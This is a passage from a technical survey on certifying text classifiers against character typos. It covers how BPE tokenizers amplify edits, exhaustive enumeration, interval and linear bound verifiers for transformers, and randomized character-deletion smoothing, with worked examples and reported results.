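In the last row, inserting one character can change every token. When the tokenizer builds the first ab in "abcabcabc", no c precedes it, so it merges with the c that follows to make abc. The next ab then has no free c before it, and the pattern repeats. With an extra c at the front, the first ab merges with that c instead, because (c, ab) has priority. This leaves the following c free for the next ab, and so on to the end of the text. For n copies of "abc", the two token lists have no tokens in common and are n + 1 edits apart, so no finite K exists for this tokenizer. The result depends on the exact merging procedure. A tokenizer that applies one rule everywhere it can before looking for the next would produce ab, cab, cab, c before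 the edit and cab, cab, cab, c after it, which are one edit apart.

If the boundary changes are confined to a bounded part of the text, the token distance is also bounded. Nidhögg shows that if adding a character at the front changes boundaries only within the first p positions of the old text, the token distance is at most p + 1, because the tokens after those positions stay the same. The converse is false, with the rule (a, a) as a counterexample.

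### Text added at the end and text added at the front

Berglund and van der Merwe had already studied one side of the problem in 2023. They proved that adding text at the end of a string can change at most its last m tokens, where m is the number of merge rules. Their proof follows the rules in order of priority. The new text can cause the highest-priority rule to cross at most one old token boundary, the next rule at most one more, and so on. (They assume that earlier rules build every multi-character part that a later rule uses.)

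Their example shows that the count can be reached. It uses the four rules d + e, c + de, b + cde and a + bcde. None of them applies to "abcd", which stays four tokens. Adding an e at the end allows the first rule to make de, then the second to make cde, and so on, until the single token abcde has replaced all four original tokens.

Multiplying m by the length of the longest token turns this into a bound in characters. For GPT-2, with 50,000 rules and a longest token of 128 bytes, the bound is 6.4 million bytes. Nidhögg computed the exact value for GPT-2's merge list as 119 bytes. Once at least 119 bytes follow a token, no text added at the end can change it. The general bound is more than 50,000 times too large because it assumes that the rules form one long chain in which each interferes with the next, while real merge lists contain only short chains.

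A typo in the middle of a text is harder to handle because it changes what comes before all the later text. Berglund and van der Merwe knew that the effect of such a change could spread without limit, and the three-rule list with "abcabcabc" comes from them. Their random tests suggested that the effect is often finite, but they left open whether some easily checked property identifies the merge lists for which it is infinite.

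### A bound for ordered merge lists

Nidhögg's preprint, dated November 2026, answers this question and also bounds the token distance. It is new, has a single author, and discloses that language models helped derive the proofs, which the author then verified. Anyone basing a certificate on its theorems should check them first. The preprint also treats the merge list as the entire tokenizer, omitting the pre-tokenizer.

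The main results depend on an ordering condition: every rule that produces a token must come before every rule that uses it. The list (c, ab), (ab, c), (a, b) violates this, since its last rule produces the ab that the other two need. Under the condition, tokenizing amounts to one pass through the text per rule, in order of priority. Nidhögg proves that one inserted, deleted or substituted symbol can then change at most

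(m + 1)(m + 2) / 2

tokens, where m is the number of rules. Symbols are whatever units the merging starts from. For GPT-2 these are bytes, not characters.

The proof compares the two tokenizations after each pass and divides them into stretches where they agree and clusters where they differ. Let c be the number of clusters and w their total size, counting the longer side of each. Editing each cluster separately turns one list into the other, so the token distance is at most w. Before the first pass there is one cluster of size one, the edited symbol. Each pass can increase w by at most c + 1. A rule that joins two different tokens does not increase c, while a rule that joins a token to a copy of itself can increase c by one. In the worst case every rule is of the self-joining kind, c takes the values 1, 2, …, m before the successive passes, and

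w ≤ 1 + 2 + 3 + … + (m + 1) = (m + 1)(m + 2) / 2.

Self-joining rules can create differences far from the edit because they pair up runs of identical tokens and leave a remainder. With the rules (a, a) and (aa, aa), eleven a's become

aaaa, aaaa, aa, a.

If someone inserts a b after the third a, the tokens become

aa, a, b, aaaa, aaaa.

The remainder aa, a has moved from the end to just before the b. Turning one list into the other takes five edits, even though the long tokens are the same in both. For two rules, the general bound is six.

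One might hope that the true maximum grows more slowly than m². Small cases encourage that hope. Nidhögg searched merge lists over two letters exhaustively and found maxima of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 for one to five rules, including all 308,816 ordered lists of five rules. This looks like 2m + 1. But the pattern fails at six rules, and for m ≥ 7 Nidhögg constructs lists in which one insertion changes at least

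floor((m² + 11m + 20) / 10)

tokens. No linear formula can therefore hold for all ordered merge lists. An extrapolation from the five exhaustive searches would have given a false value of K.

### What the bound gives for GPT-2

GPT-2's 50,000 rules all satisfy the ordering condition, so K is finite. The formula gives

K ≤ 50,001 × 50,002 / 2 = 1,250,075,001.

The theorem is useless in practice because it improves on the trivial bound only for texts longer than a billion bytes. A text of N bytes has at most N tokens, and at most N + 1 after a one-byte insertion, so one edit can never cause more than N + 1 token edits.

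A sharper version of the theorem uses the number of rules that join a token to itself. GPT-2 has 244, which lowers the bound to about 12.3 million. This is a hundred times smaller but still far too large. If no self-joining rules were active, the bound would be linear, at 1 + 3k/2 rounded up, where k is the number of rules that ever apply. For 50,000 rules, the bound would still be 75,001.

For ordered lists, Nidhögg proves that boundary movement is unbounded exactly when some rule joins a token to itself and two copies of that token can be adjacent when the rule is applied. The 244 rules in GPT-2's list all meet this condition, so boundary movement is unbounded for GPT-2. The highest-priority one, which joins l to l, is the forty-second merge. With only the first 41 merges, boundaries could move by at most three positions, but once the forty-second is included, an extra l in front of a long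 run of l's can shift every pairing in the run.

Newer vocabularies reach this point sooner:

| Merge list | Rules | Self-joining rules | Highest-priority one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 244 | 42nd merge, l + l |
| cl100k_base (OpenAI) | 100,000 | 305 | 1st merge, two spaces |
| o200k_base (OpenAI) | 199,742 | 513 | 1st merge, two spaces |
| Llama 3, derived list | 127,066 | 454 | 1st merge, two spaces |

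Berglund and van der Merwe's impression that unbounded effects are rare therefore does not hold for these four lists. But it is less wrong than it appears from the table, because the effect depends on which character is added. With GPT-2's first 800 merges, 30 of the 78 symbols that occur can move boundaries without limit when placed at the front of a text. The other 48 can move them by at most nine positions.

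In the Llama 3 row, the quadratic bound covers a derived list of 127,066 merge rules, not Llama 3's actual tokenizer. Meta's published list has 280,147 merges and breaks the ordering condition at its second merge, which uses a token of three spaces that only a later merge produces. Nidhögg derived the shorter list from the token ranks in the vocabulary. The derived list is ordered, but it disagrees with the published one on 110 vocabulary entries, because in the real procedure a high-priority merge sometimes can't apply until a low-priority one has produced its parts.

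### Testing a particular tokenizer

Nidhögg gives a test for tokenizers that do not meet the ordering condition. It decides whether K is finite for any merge list, again without a pre-tokenizer. The test runs two copies of an automaton side by side, one following the tokens of the original text and the other following those of the edited text. Both copies read the same characters except at the edit. If both complete a token at the same place after the edit, the two tokenizations are identical from there on. The test therefore removes the steps where both copies complete a token together and examines the loops that remain, since the tokenizations can keep differing indefinitely only through a loop.

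K is finite exactly when, on every loop, the two copies produce token sequences that are rotations of each other. With the rule (a, a), both copies produce the token aa on each trip around the loop, shifted by one letter. A thousand trips add a thousand matching tokens to each list, so the distance stays at 1. With the three-rule list, one copy produces the token abc and the other produces cab. These never match, so each trip adds another edit. If K is infinite, the test returns a stretch of text, and anyone can run the tokenizer on repeated copies of it to confirm that the distance grows.

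The test runs in time polynomial in the total length of the rules, but it may still be impractical for a real vocabulary. Nidhögg's program for the closely related graph of boundary movement ran out of memory on GPT-2 beyond the first 800 merges. Once K is known to be finite, the preprint's method takes exponential time to find its exact value.

An older line of work addresses the same problem with transducers. As Nidhögg describes it, the robustness analysis of Samanta and colleagues takes a string transducer, a limit on the number of input edits and a proposed factor K. It decides whether two inputs within that limit can have outputs more than K times as far apart as the inputs are. Setting the limit to one edit therefore tests whether K is valid. The method needs memory exponential in the number of edits, which is not a problem for a single edit, but the transducer for a full vocabulary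 may itself be very large. The method accepts any transducer that meets its definition, so in principle it could analyze the pre-tokenizer and the merge rules together, using the constructions from the previous section.

There is also a way to bound K from two smaller measurements. Let q be the number of bytes before the end of a text that added text can still affect, and let C be the largest token distance that one character added at the front can cause. Consider an insertion in the middle of a text. All tokens more than q bytes before the insertion stay the same. The remaining bytes before the insertion, at most q of them, can be treated as characters added to the front of the unchanged text that follows. Removing them one by one from the original costs at most qC token edits, and putting them back together with the inserted character costs at most (q + 1)C. Hence

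token distance ≤ (2q + 1)C.

For GPT-2, q is 129, so the bound is 259C. Nidhögg's measurements of GPT-2 do not include C, but C is at least 1, so this bound cannot give a K below 259. That is far smaller than 1.25 billion, but a token certificate would still need a radius of several hundred to cover one typo.

### A usable bound from the pre-tokenizer

Ignoring the pre-tokenizer simplifies the mathematics but gives a much looser bound. Most deployed tokenizers merge only within the pieces the pre-tokenizer produces, so an edit that stays within one piece and doesn't move any piece boundaries changes only that piece's tokens.

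Suppose the edited piece has L bytes. Each token contains at least one byte, so the piece has at most L tokens before the edit and at most L + 1 after the insertion of one byte. The distance between two lists is never more than the length of the longer one: substitute along the shorter list and insert the rest. Therefore

token distance ≤ L + 1.

For a six-letter word like "boston", the bound is 7. For an eight-letter word it is 9, the value of K that made a certificate of five token edits useless. If the inserted character takes b bytes, the bound is L + b. The argument uses only the separation into pieces and the fact that every token takes up at least one byte. Unlike the theorems about merge lists, it does not depend on the ordering condition or the details of the merging procedure, so it also applies to WordPiece and Unigram tokenizers.

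The bound L + 1 can be exact. Under the rule (a, b), "ab" has two letters, and changing it to "acb" takes three token edits. For most real words the bound is too high, because an edited word rarely splits into single letters. Tokenizing every one-edit variant of a word gives the exact maximum. With Sennrich and colleagues' four toy rules, the worst of the 281 variants of "lower" are four token edits from the original, while the length bound is seven, counting the end-of-word mark as a symbol.

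For several edits, adding up the lengths of the affected pieces gives a tighter bound than multiplying by K. If k single-byte edits do not change the cuts, the total distance is at most the summed length of the k longest pieces, plus k. In "the boston office closed", two typos in different words cause at most 7 + 7 = 14 token edits. Two typos in the same word cause at most 6 + 2 = 8, because the second cannot break up tokens that the first has already broken.

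Jones and colleagues' adversary may make one edit in every word. If every word in a sentence is a single token, this adversary can change every token, so a certificate would need a radius at least as large as the number of tokens in the sentence. As explained above, a useful classifier cannot have such a certificate, and better bounds on K do not help. A proof for this case has to use the fact that typos produce only certain token sequences, not all sequences within some distance.

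### When the cuts move

The bound L + 1 fails if the edit changes where the pre-tokenizer cuts. In the "Hi," example from the previous section, deleting the final "I" made GPT-2's tokenizer merge the two line breaks before it. The deleted piece was one byte long, so the bound is two token edits, but the true distance is three (one substitution for the merged line breaks and two deletions).

A version that always holds looks for the nearest cuts on each side of the edit that both texts share, such that all pieces beyond them are the same in both. If the stretch between those cuts has M bytes before the edit and M′ bytes after it, then

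token distance ≤ max(M, M′).

In the "Hi," example, the stretch runs from the first line break to the end of the text. It is three bytes long before the edit, and the bound of 3 is exact. Deleting the space in "boston office" joins two pieces into a stretch of twelve letters, so at most twelve of BERT's tokens can change. Getting a bound for all permitted edits to a text requires running the pre-tokenizer on each edited version and taking the largest stretch. This takes much less compute than running a language model on each version.

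The bound is small only when the pre-tokenizer cuts the text into short pieces. Berglund and van der Merwe point to languages written without spaces and to computer code, from which programmers often strip unnecessary spaces to reduce file sizes, as cases where cuts can be rare. A Chinese clause of twenty characters typically takes up 60 bytes. If the pre-tokenizer keeps it as one piece, inserting one more character gives a bound of 63 token edits. With a SentencePiece tokenizer that does not cut at spaces, the piece may be the entire text, and the bound is no better than the trivial one.

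Forcing a cut every 20 bytes would not solve this, because an inserted letter would shift every later cut one letter to the left relative to the words, and the tokens in all the following pieces could change. The cuts must depend on nearby characters, as cuts at spaces do, so that the original and edited texts soon share a cut again after the edit.

### Average damage

Under random noise, the measured number of tokens changed per edit is much smaller than any of these bounds. Tao and colleagues (August 2026) tested five families of tokenizers. When they changed 10% of the characters, each character edit altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

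These per-edit figures are the relevant ones for judging the effect of a typo. The overall ratio between the two kinds of noise is larger, 6 to 10 at this rate, mainly because character noise affects about four times as many words.

Tao and colleagues also grouped the corrupted characters into longer and longer blocks while keeping their total share fixed. The token edit distance per token fell from 0.73 for isolated characters to 0.36 for blocks of twelve characters. As in the calculation for "boston" and "office", an adversary with a fixed number of typos does the most damage to the token sequence by putting them in different words.

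However, edits that change the token sequence equally can affect the model's output differently. At equal token edit distance, a word edit moved the model's representation of the sentence about three times as far as a character edit. A small K makes a token certificate easier to convert into a character certificate, but does not by itself show that the classifier is robust.

The measured average also cannot replace K. Under the toy rules, the 281 one-edit variants of "lower" are on average 2.6 token edits away, but 49 of them, including the ordinary word "lowers", are four away. If K were set to 3 by rounding up the average, a certificate for three token edits would appear to cover every one-character typo, even though the classifier might give a different answer on any of those 49 variants.

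## Checking every edit by enumeration or interval bounds

A certificate for all token sequences within some distance covers so many irrelevant sequences that it is rarely informative about typos. The alternative is to work with the texts an adversary can produce. If there are few enough, a program can run the classifier on each one. Otherwise, interval bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on the network's output for all of them together.

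### Running the classifier on every edited text

Enumeration generates every text in the perturbation set, tokenizes each one with the deployed tokenizer, runs the network, and compares the label with the original. If all the labels agree, the prediction is certified for that set; otherwise, the search has found a harmful edit. The check is exact, so certified accuracy equals robust accuracy. Enumeration works for any deterministic classifier, even one that the analyst can only query. It also needs no separate analysis of the tokenizer, because running the real one accounts for shifted token boundaries, "unknown" tokens and the truncation of long inputs.

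The drawback is the cost. Take a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 27 symbols (the lowercase letters and the space). By the counting formula given earlier, one edit can produce at most

200 × 53 + 27 = 10,627

texts. Two edits in sequence give about 10,627² = 113 million combinations, but most pairs of edits lead to the same text in either order, which leaves roughly 56 million. For three edits, the six possible orders reduce 10,627³ to about 200 billion. The times below assume a classifier that processes 1,000 texts per second.

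| Edits allowed | Texts to check | Time for one input | Time for 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,627 | 11 seconds | 3 hours |
| 2 | about 56 million | 16 hours | 1.8 years |
| 3 | about 200 billion | 6 years | 6,000 years |

Inputs that fail are cheaper, since the loop can stop at the first changed label.

Allowing fewer kinds of edit makes it practical to check more edits per text. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allowed only one replacement for each letter, a neighbour on the keyboard. One of their example sentences has 26 letters, so up to three typos give 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 variants. Among their movie-review sentences, the largest set for three typos had 1,436,026 texts, and they checked them all. For longer news articles they stopped at two typos, with up to 260,282 texts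 per article.

Enumeration is usually the right choice for an offline evaluation with one edit per text and an ordinary alphabet. It is less suitable for a service that must certify each message on arrival, because every message requires ten thousand runs of the model. It remains infeasible when the adversary may edit every word of a longer text.

### Pushing a box through the network

Interval bound propagation replaces the list of inputs with a range for each number in the network. A small example shows the steps. Suppose the network represents each word by two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The original word is (2, 1), and the adversary can replace it with (1, 2) or (2, 2). The network computes

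h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
score = 2h₁ − h₂ + 2

and answers "positive" if the score is above zero.

1. Enclose the three words in the smallest box, which is x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ in [1, 2].
2. Bound the sums. For the lower limit, take the lower end of each number with a plus sign and the upper end of each number with a minus sign. For the upper limit, do the reverse. This puts x₁ + x₂ − 2 in [0, 2] and x₁ − x₂ in [−1, 1].
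3. Apply max(0, ·) to both ends, which puts h₁ in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1].
4. Bound the score. Its lower limit is 2·0 − 1 + 2 = 1, and its upper limit is 2·2 − 0 + 2 = 6.

The whole range is positive, so the answer cannot change. The actual scores of the three words are 3, 4 and 6, so the lower limit of 1 is 2 below the true minimum. Half of this gap arises because the box contains the point (1, 1), which has a score of 2 but doesn't correspond to any word. The other half arises because step 4 combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1, although no point in the box produces both values.

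Without the constant 2 in the score, the actual scores are 1, 2 and 4, so the classifier is still robust, but the computed range is [−1, 4] and the proof fails. Each further layer can loosen the range in the same way.

Transformers also use attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from the others. That requires rules for multiplication and for softmax, the function that turns scores into weights that sum to 1. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, derived both. The product of two ranges has its extremes among the four products of their endpoints. A softmax weight is largest when its own score is at the upper limit u and all the others are at their lower limits l:

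largest weight of word c = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + sum of exp(l_j) over the other words).

If two words each have a score between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. These ranges allow both weights to be 0.73 at once, which is impossible because the weights must sum to 1, and the error carries into the later layers.

### Certified typos and synonyms in 2019

A plain box suits an adversary who can change every position, but it is wasteful when the limit is three typos in the whole text. A box around all three-typo variants also contains texts with every letter replaced. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues therefore used a tighter shape. Let x be the vector for the whole sentence and p₁ and p₂ the vectors for two variants with one typo each, in different places. The variant with both typos is

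x + (p₁ − x) + (p₂ − x) = ½[x + 2(p₁ − x)] + ½[x + 2(p₂ − x)].

An input with two typos lies halfway between two points, each of which doubles the change from one of the typos. To cover up to δ typos, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues move every one-typo variant δ times as far from the original input x and take the region those points span. They pass each point through the first layer, record the smallest and largest value of every unit, and use ordinary interval bounds for the remaining layers.

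Their small character-level networks had one convolutional layer with 100 filters, an averaging step, and one to three further layers. They trained some to minimise the guaranteed worst-case error as well as the usual error. They measured the following results on the movie-review sentences, allowing up to three keyboard typos.

| Training method | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy by exhaustive check |
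|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| with random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| with attacks added | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| with interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Training with interval bounds lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 points, but it made the network robust on nearly every sentence it still classified correctly. The interval proofs certified almost as many of its sentences as the exhaustive check did. The bounds were very loose on networks trained in other ways. On news topic classification with up to two typos, the same training gave 87.1% robust accuracy, measured by exhaustive check.

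Jia and colleagues let the adversary replace every word with one of up to eight near-synonyms. The movie reviews they tested had a median of 10³¹ variants, so they could not check every one. Instead, they put a box around the vectors of the permitted words at each position. Their best model, a convolutional network trained with interval bounds, had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on 1,000 reviews. Its ordinary accuracy was 81%, compared with 89% under ordinary training. Computing the thousand certificates took five seconds. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, a small attention model reached 72.4%.

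In both papers, an edited text has as many input units as the original. A typo replaces one character vector with another, and a synonym replaces one word vector with another, so each position can have its own range. The formula for two typos also depends on this, because it adds difference vectors, which is only possible if all the variants have the same length. Jia and colleagues expected that interval bounds could in principle handle typos, but left word insertions and deletions open.

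### Where a subword tokenizer breaks the method

In the earlier example, "the boston office closed" has four tokens and "the bosfon office closed" has six, so a box built from four positions cannot contain the second sentence.

Padding the shorter sequence to six positions would make the two comparable. The range at the third position would then need to cover both "office" and "##sf", and the range at the fourth both "closed" and "##on". Positions five and six would have to cover padding as well as the displaced words. If the typo can be in any word and can add one, two or three tokens, each later position must cover several words of the sentence. The proof would still be valid, but it would require the classifier's prediction to stay the same even when words the typo didn't change are scrambled.

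The edited word itself also gives a wide box. Both 2019 papers found that interval proofs depend on how close together the vectors of the alternative words are. When Huang, Stanforth and colleagues switched to word vectors that place synonyms close together, the share of examples they could verify rose by up to 33.2%. Jia and colleagues could not get above 52.2% certified accuracy until they trained an extra layer that transforms the word vectors before the box is computed.

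Token fragments have no such relationship. In the toy tokenizer for "lower", the first position of a three-token variant can hold 28 different tokens, and most have nothing in common except that they result from a typo. If their vectors were random draws from the vocabulary, a box around them would span on average about 93% of the vocabulary's values in each coordinate, because the range of n random draws contains on average a share (n − 1)/(n + 1) of all values. Real fragments are not random draws, but *Small Data, Big Noise* found large embedding shifts for edits that break a token, which also suggests that the box would be wide.

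### Splitting the cases by token count

Writing a separate proof for each length can solve the length problem without approximation. The construction below, which assumes one edit per text, is an illustration rather than a published method.

1. For each word, list its one-edit variants and tokenize them.
2. Group the variants of that word by their number of tokens.
3. For each group, build an input with boxes only at the positions of the edited word. All other words have their exact vectors, at the positions they occupy when the edited word has that many tokens.
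4. Bound the network's output for each group. The text is certified if every group passes.

For "the lower office", with the toy tokenizer for "lower" and one token for each of the other words, there are four groups:

| Tokens in the edited word | Variants, including "lower" itself | Length of the sequence | Position of "office" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 105 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 125 | 6 | 6 |
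| 5 | 49 | 7 | 7 |

This covers every edit to "lower", because each of the 282 spellings is in exactly one group and inside that group's boxes. The shift of "office" no longer loosens the bounds, since its position is known within each group.

Edits that add, remove or replace a space do not fit these groups because they change where the pre-tokenizer splits the text. If only one edit is allowed, the simplest solution is to run the classifier on every text that such an edit can produce. A 200-character text of 40 words has about 1,400 of these variants.

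If each word has four possible token counts, that 40-word text needs 160 proofs for edits inside words. An interval proof takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, so the proofs take much less computation than full enumeration. Two edits in different words produce about 12,500 groups, compared with tens of millions of texts. But an adversary who may edit all 40 words produces 4⁴⁰ groups, more than 10²⁴, so splitting the edits by token count does not help against the adversary of Jones and colleagues.

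The boxes are also as wide as before and still contain the many token combinations that no single edit produces. In a deep transformer, the resulting ranges would probably be too wide to certify anything. For a single edit, enumeration is feasible and exact, so the split adds little. It becomes worth considering at two or three edits, but only with much tighter bounds than plain intervals.

### What transformer verifiers can handle

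*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) described the first verifier for transformers. It bounds each unit by linear functions of the input instead of two constants, which preserves some information about which values can occur together.

In the two-number example without the constant 2, x₁ + x₂ − 2 is never negative inside the box, so max(0, ·) leaves it unchanged. Since x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], max(0, x₁ − x₂) is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Together these give

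score ≥ 2(x₁ + x₂ − 2) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 4.5.

The minimum over the box is −0.5, which is better than the −1 from intervals but still negative, so it doesn't certify the example. For the three actual words, the formula gives 1, 2 and 3.5. These are all positive, so the linear bound certifies an example on which intervals failed.

As another illustration, the same idea could improve the case split. A linear bound is a sum with a separate part for each word, so if the adversary edits several words, one can look up the worst variant of each word separately and add the results, without forming the combinations. Shi and colleagues instead take the minimum over a ball of radius ε around each perturbed word's vector, and keep the number of positions fixed.

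*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) replaced the linear bounds with zonotopes, shapes that record how uncertain quantities vary together. The paper reports certified radii 28 times larger on average than those of the best earlier method. It also certifies long texts in which the adversary could replace every word with any of its synonyms, where enumeration would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer. Other researchers worked on individual operations. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) tightened the bounds for softmax and tested them on small attention networks that classify images of handwritten digits.

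BuFFeT, a recent verifier, shows how large a model these methods can now handle. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves the bounds on products. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most x and at most y. The verifier of Shi and colleagues always uses the first bound. BuFFeT uses a mixture, (1 − α)x + αy, and searches for the α that gives the best final result.

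Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested BuFFeT on transformers with one, two, three and six layers and on TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer version of BERT. In each task the adversary could move the vector of one word. On the six-layer models, BuFFeT certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method. The search took an average of 974 seconds per task on movie-review sentences, compared with 11 for the earlier method. For TinyBERT the times were 281 and 4 seconds. They describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage" and note that a ball around a word's vector may contain few vectors of real words. A larger ε therefore does not necessarily cover more typos.

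Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, explains part of the difficulty. An attention head compares a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from all the positions it can attend to. If the query and keys can all vary within boxes, finding the head's exact worst output is NP-hard even with only two tokens, which means no efficient general algorithm is known. If each position instead has a list of permitted tokens, an efficient algorithm finds the exact worst output for that head. A tokenizer produces such lists once the token count is fixed, but they describe only the inputs to the first layer.

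For small continuous changes, Ataei also gives a bound that is typically 4 to 20 times tighter than that of a standard linear method on the attention heads of the smallest GPT-2. Those results apply to single heads, and a certificate for a classifier would have to combine the bounds for all 144 heads through the model's twelve layers.

None of these verifiers takes a set of character edits as its input. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no deterministic method, apart from enumeration, that certifies a pretrained subword transformer against character edits. Several papers come close:

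- Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, certify very large sets of string transformations that a user defines, but for recurrent networks.
- *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) aims to extend that approach to decoder-only transformers, including insertions, deletions and swaps. It notes that balls around embeddings capture only word substitutions.
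- *NLP Verification* (2024) generates variants of a sentence with character insertions, deletions and replacements, embeds them, and draws a box around the results. The box covers a typo outside the generated sample only if its embedding happens to fall inside.
- *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) gives a deterministic certificate for character edits, but for models that read characters.

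### Attacks as an upper limit

True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so loose bounds can underestimate it by no more than the gap between the two. For Jia and colleagues' convolutional network, a genetic algorithm that searched for harmful synonyms left 75.0% of reviews correctly classified. Certified accuracy was 74.2%, so the interval bounds underestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.8 points. For the same architecture trained on randomly altered reviews, accuracy was 35.2% under attack and 0.3% certified, so true robust accuracy could be anywhere between those figures.

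A wide gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can also come from a weak attack. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues' network trained on attacks had 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose the letters to replace, but 25.8% under the exhaustive check, so HotFlip overstated its robustness by 49 percentage points. A verifier that certified 25% of those sentences would have been almost exact, but it would have looked very loose compared with the HotFlip result. Where one-edit enumeration is feasible, running it on a sample of inputs shows how much of the gap is due to the attack and how much to the proof.

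The attack must stay inside the certificate's perturbation set. A successful two-edit attack doesn't show how loose a one-edit certificate is. A single successful attack within the set limits the certified radius for that input. If two edits change the label, no method of proof can certify a radius above 1. The beam search of Jones and colleagues and the gradient search of Liu, Yu and colleagues both provide such limits for subword models.

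Better bounds are not worth pursuing for BERT against an adversary who can make one typo per word, because its robust accuracy is at most 6.6%. A useful certificate against that adversary requires a different classifier.

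## Certifying by randomly deleting characters before tokenization

To apply randomized smoothing to typos, the system deletes characters at random from many copies of a text, runs the ordinary classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The certificate depends only on the size of the majority, so it needs no analysis of the tokenizer or the network.

Write D(x) for a randomly shortened copy of x. As before, F is the tokenizer and network together. The score of a label y is the probability that a shortened copy receives it:

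score of y at x = Pr[F(D(x)) = y].

One wrong letter can change the output of F abruptly, because it can replace one token with three. But it can change the score only a little, because at a high deletion rate the wrong letter is missing from most copies. Those copies could equally have come from the original text, so F labels them the same way, however it tokenizes them. The proof treats F as a black box, so it also covers lowercasing, "unknown" tokens and the truncation of long inputs, provided that these steps come after the deletion.

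### The order of deletion and tokenization

The proof counts edits to the sequence from which the noise deletes. An engineer can delete characters and then tokenize what remains, or tokenize first and then delete tokens. Changing "boston" to "bosfon" in "the boston office closed" has a different size in each case:

| Noise | Sequence it acts on | Edits the typo causes | Unit of the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
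| delete characters, then tokenize | 24 characters | 1 | characters |
| delete whole words, then tokenize | 4 words | 1 | words |
| tokenize, then delete tokens | 4 tokens | 3 | tokens |

In the last row, the tokenizer runs before the noise and lies outside the black box, so the certified radius is in tokens and must be divided by the amplification factor to get a radius in characters. In the first two rows, the tokenizer is part of F, so the proof does not depend on how it behaves. Deleting bytes instead of characters gives a radius in bytes, and a single emoji can use up four of them.

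### How far an edit can move the vote

*RS-Del* bases its proof on the longest common subsequence of two texts. This is the longest string that deletions alone can produce from both. For "boston" and "bosfon", the longest common subsequence is "boson". Suppose the noise deletes each character independently with probability p.

1. With probability p, the noise deletes the t from "boston", leaving a randomly shortened copy of "boson".
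2. With the same probability p, it deletes the f from "bosfon", which also leaves a randomly shortened copy of "boson".
3. In these two cases the copies have the same distribution, so F votes the same way on both.
4. In all other cases, which have probability 1 − p, assume the worst: every copy of the original voted for the winner, and no copy of the edited text does.

One substitution therefore lowers the winner's score by at most 1 − p. After r substitutions, the copies agree whenever the noise deletes all r of the affected characters, which has probability p^r. If the winner's score on the original text is at least m, then

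score after r substitutions ≥ m − (1 − p^r).

Insertions and deletions lower the guaranteed score less than substitutions do. If the adversary inserts a character, the noise removes it with probability p, so the score is at least pm. If the adversary deletes a character, the copies of the edited text match the copies of the original in which the noise deleted that character, which are a share p of all the original's copies. At most a share 1 − m of all the original's copies received another label, so the winning label's score is at least (p − (1 − m))/p. For p = 0.9 and m = 0.95, the guaranteed scores are 0.85 after a substitution, 0.855 after an insertion and 0.944 after a deletion.

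*RS-Del* proves that substitutions are also the worst case for any mixture of r edits, so noise that only deletes characters can certify against all three operations. The bound may be looser than necessary. Proofs for image classifiers usually find the exact worst case with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, but this approach was intractable for edit distance.

### From the vote to a radius

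The prediction is safe as long as the guaranteed score stays at or above a decision threshold v, which is 0.5 for an ordinary majority vote. Solving m − 1 + p^r ≥ v for r gives the certified radius:

r = floor( log(1 + v − m) / log p ).

With p = 0.9, m = 0.95 and v = 0.5, this is

floor( log 0.55 / log 0.9 ) = floor(5.67) = 5.

As a check, the guaranteed score is 0.95 − 1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.540 after five edits and 0.481 after six.

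A text of n characters has 2ⁿ possible deletion patterns, too many to compute the score exactly, so the system estimates it:

1. Classify 1,000 shortened copies and take the most frequent label.
2. Classify 4,000 new copies and compute a lower confidence bound m on that label's score.
3. If m is below v, abstain. Otherwise return the label and the radius.

*RS-Del* uses these sample sizes and allows each certificate a 5% probability of error. Checking every one-character edit of a 200-character text took up to 10,627 runs of the classifier, while smoothing takes 5,000 runs on much shorter texts, regardless of the radius.

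Even a unanimous vote has a limited radius. Setting m = 1 in the formula gives the largest radius possible at each deletion rate:

| Deletion rate p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest radius | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 68 | 138 |

At p = 0.5, certifying a radius of 1 requires a score of exactly 1, which no finite sample can establish. Certifying even one edit by majority vote therefore requires deleting more than half of the text.

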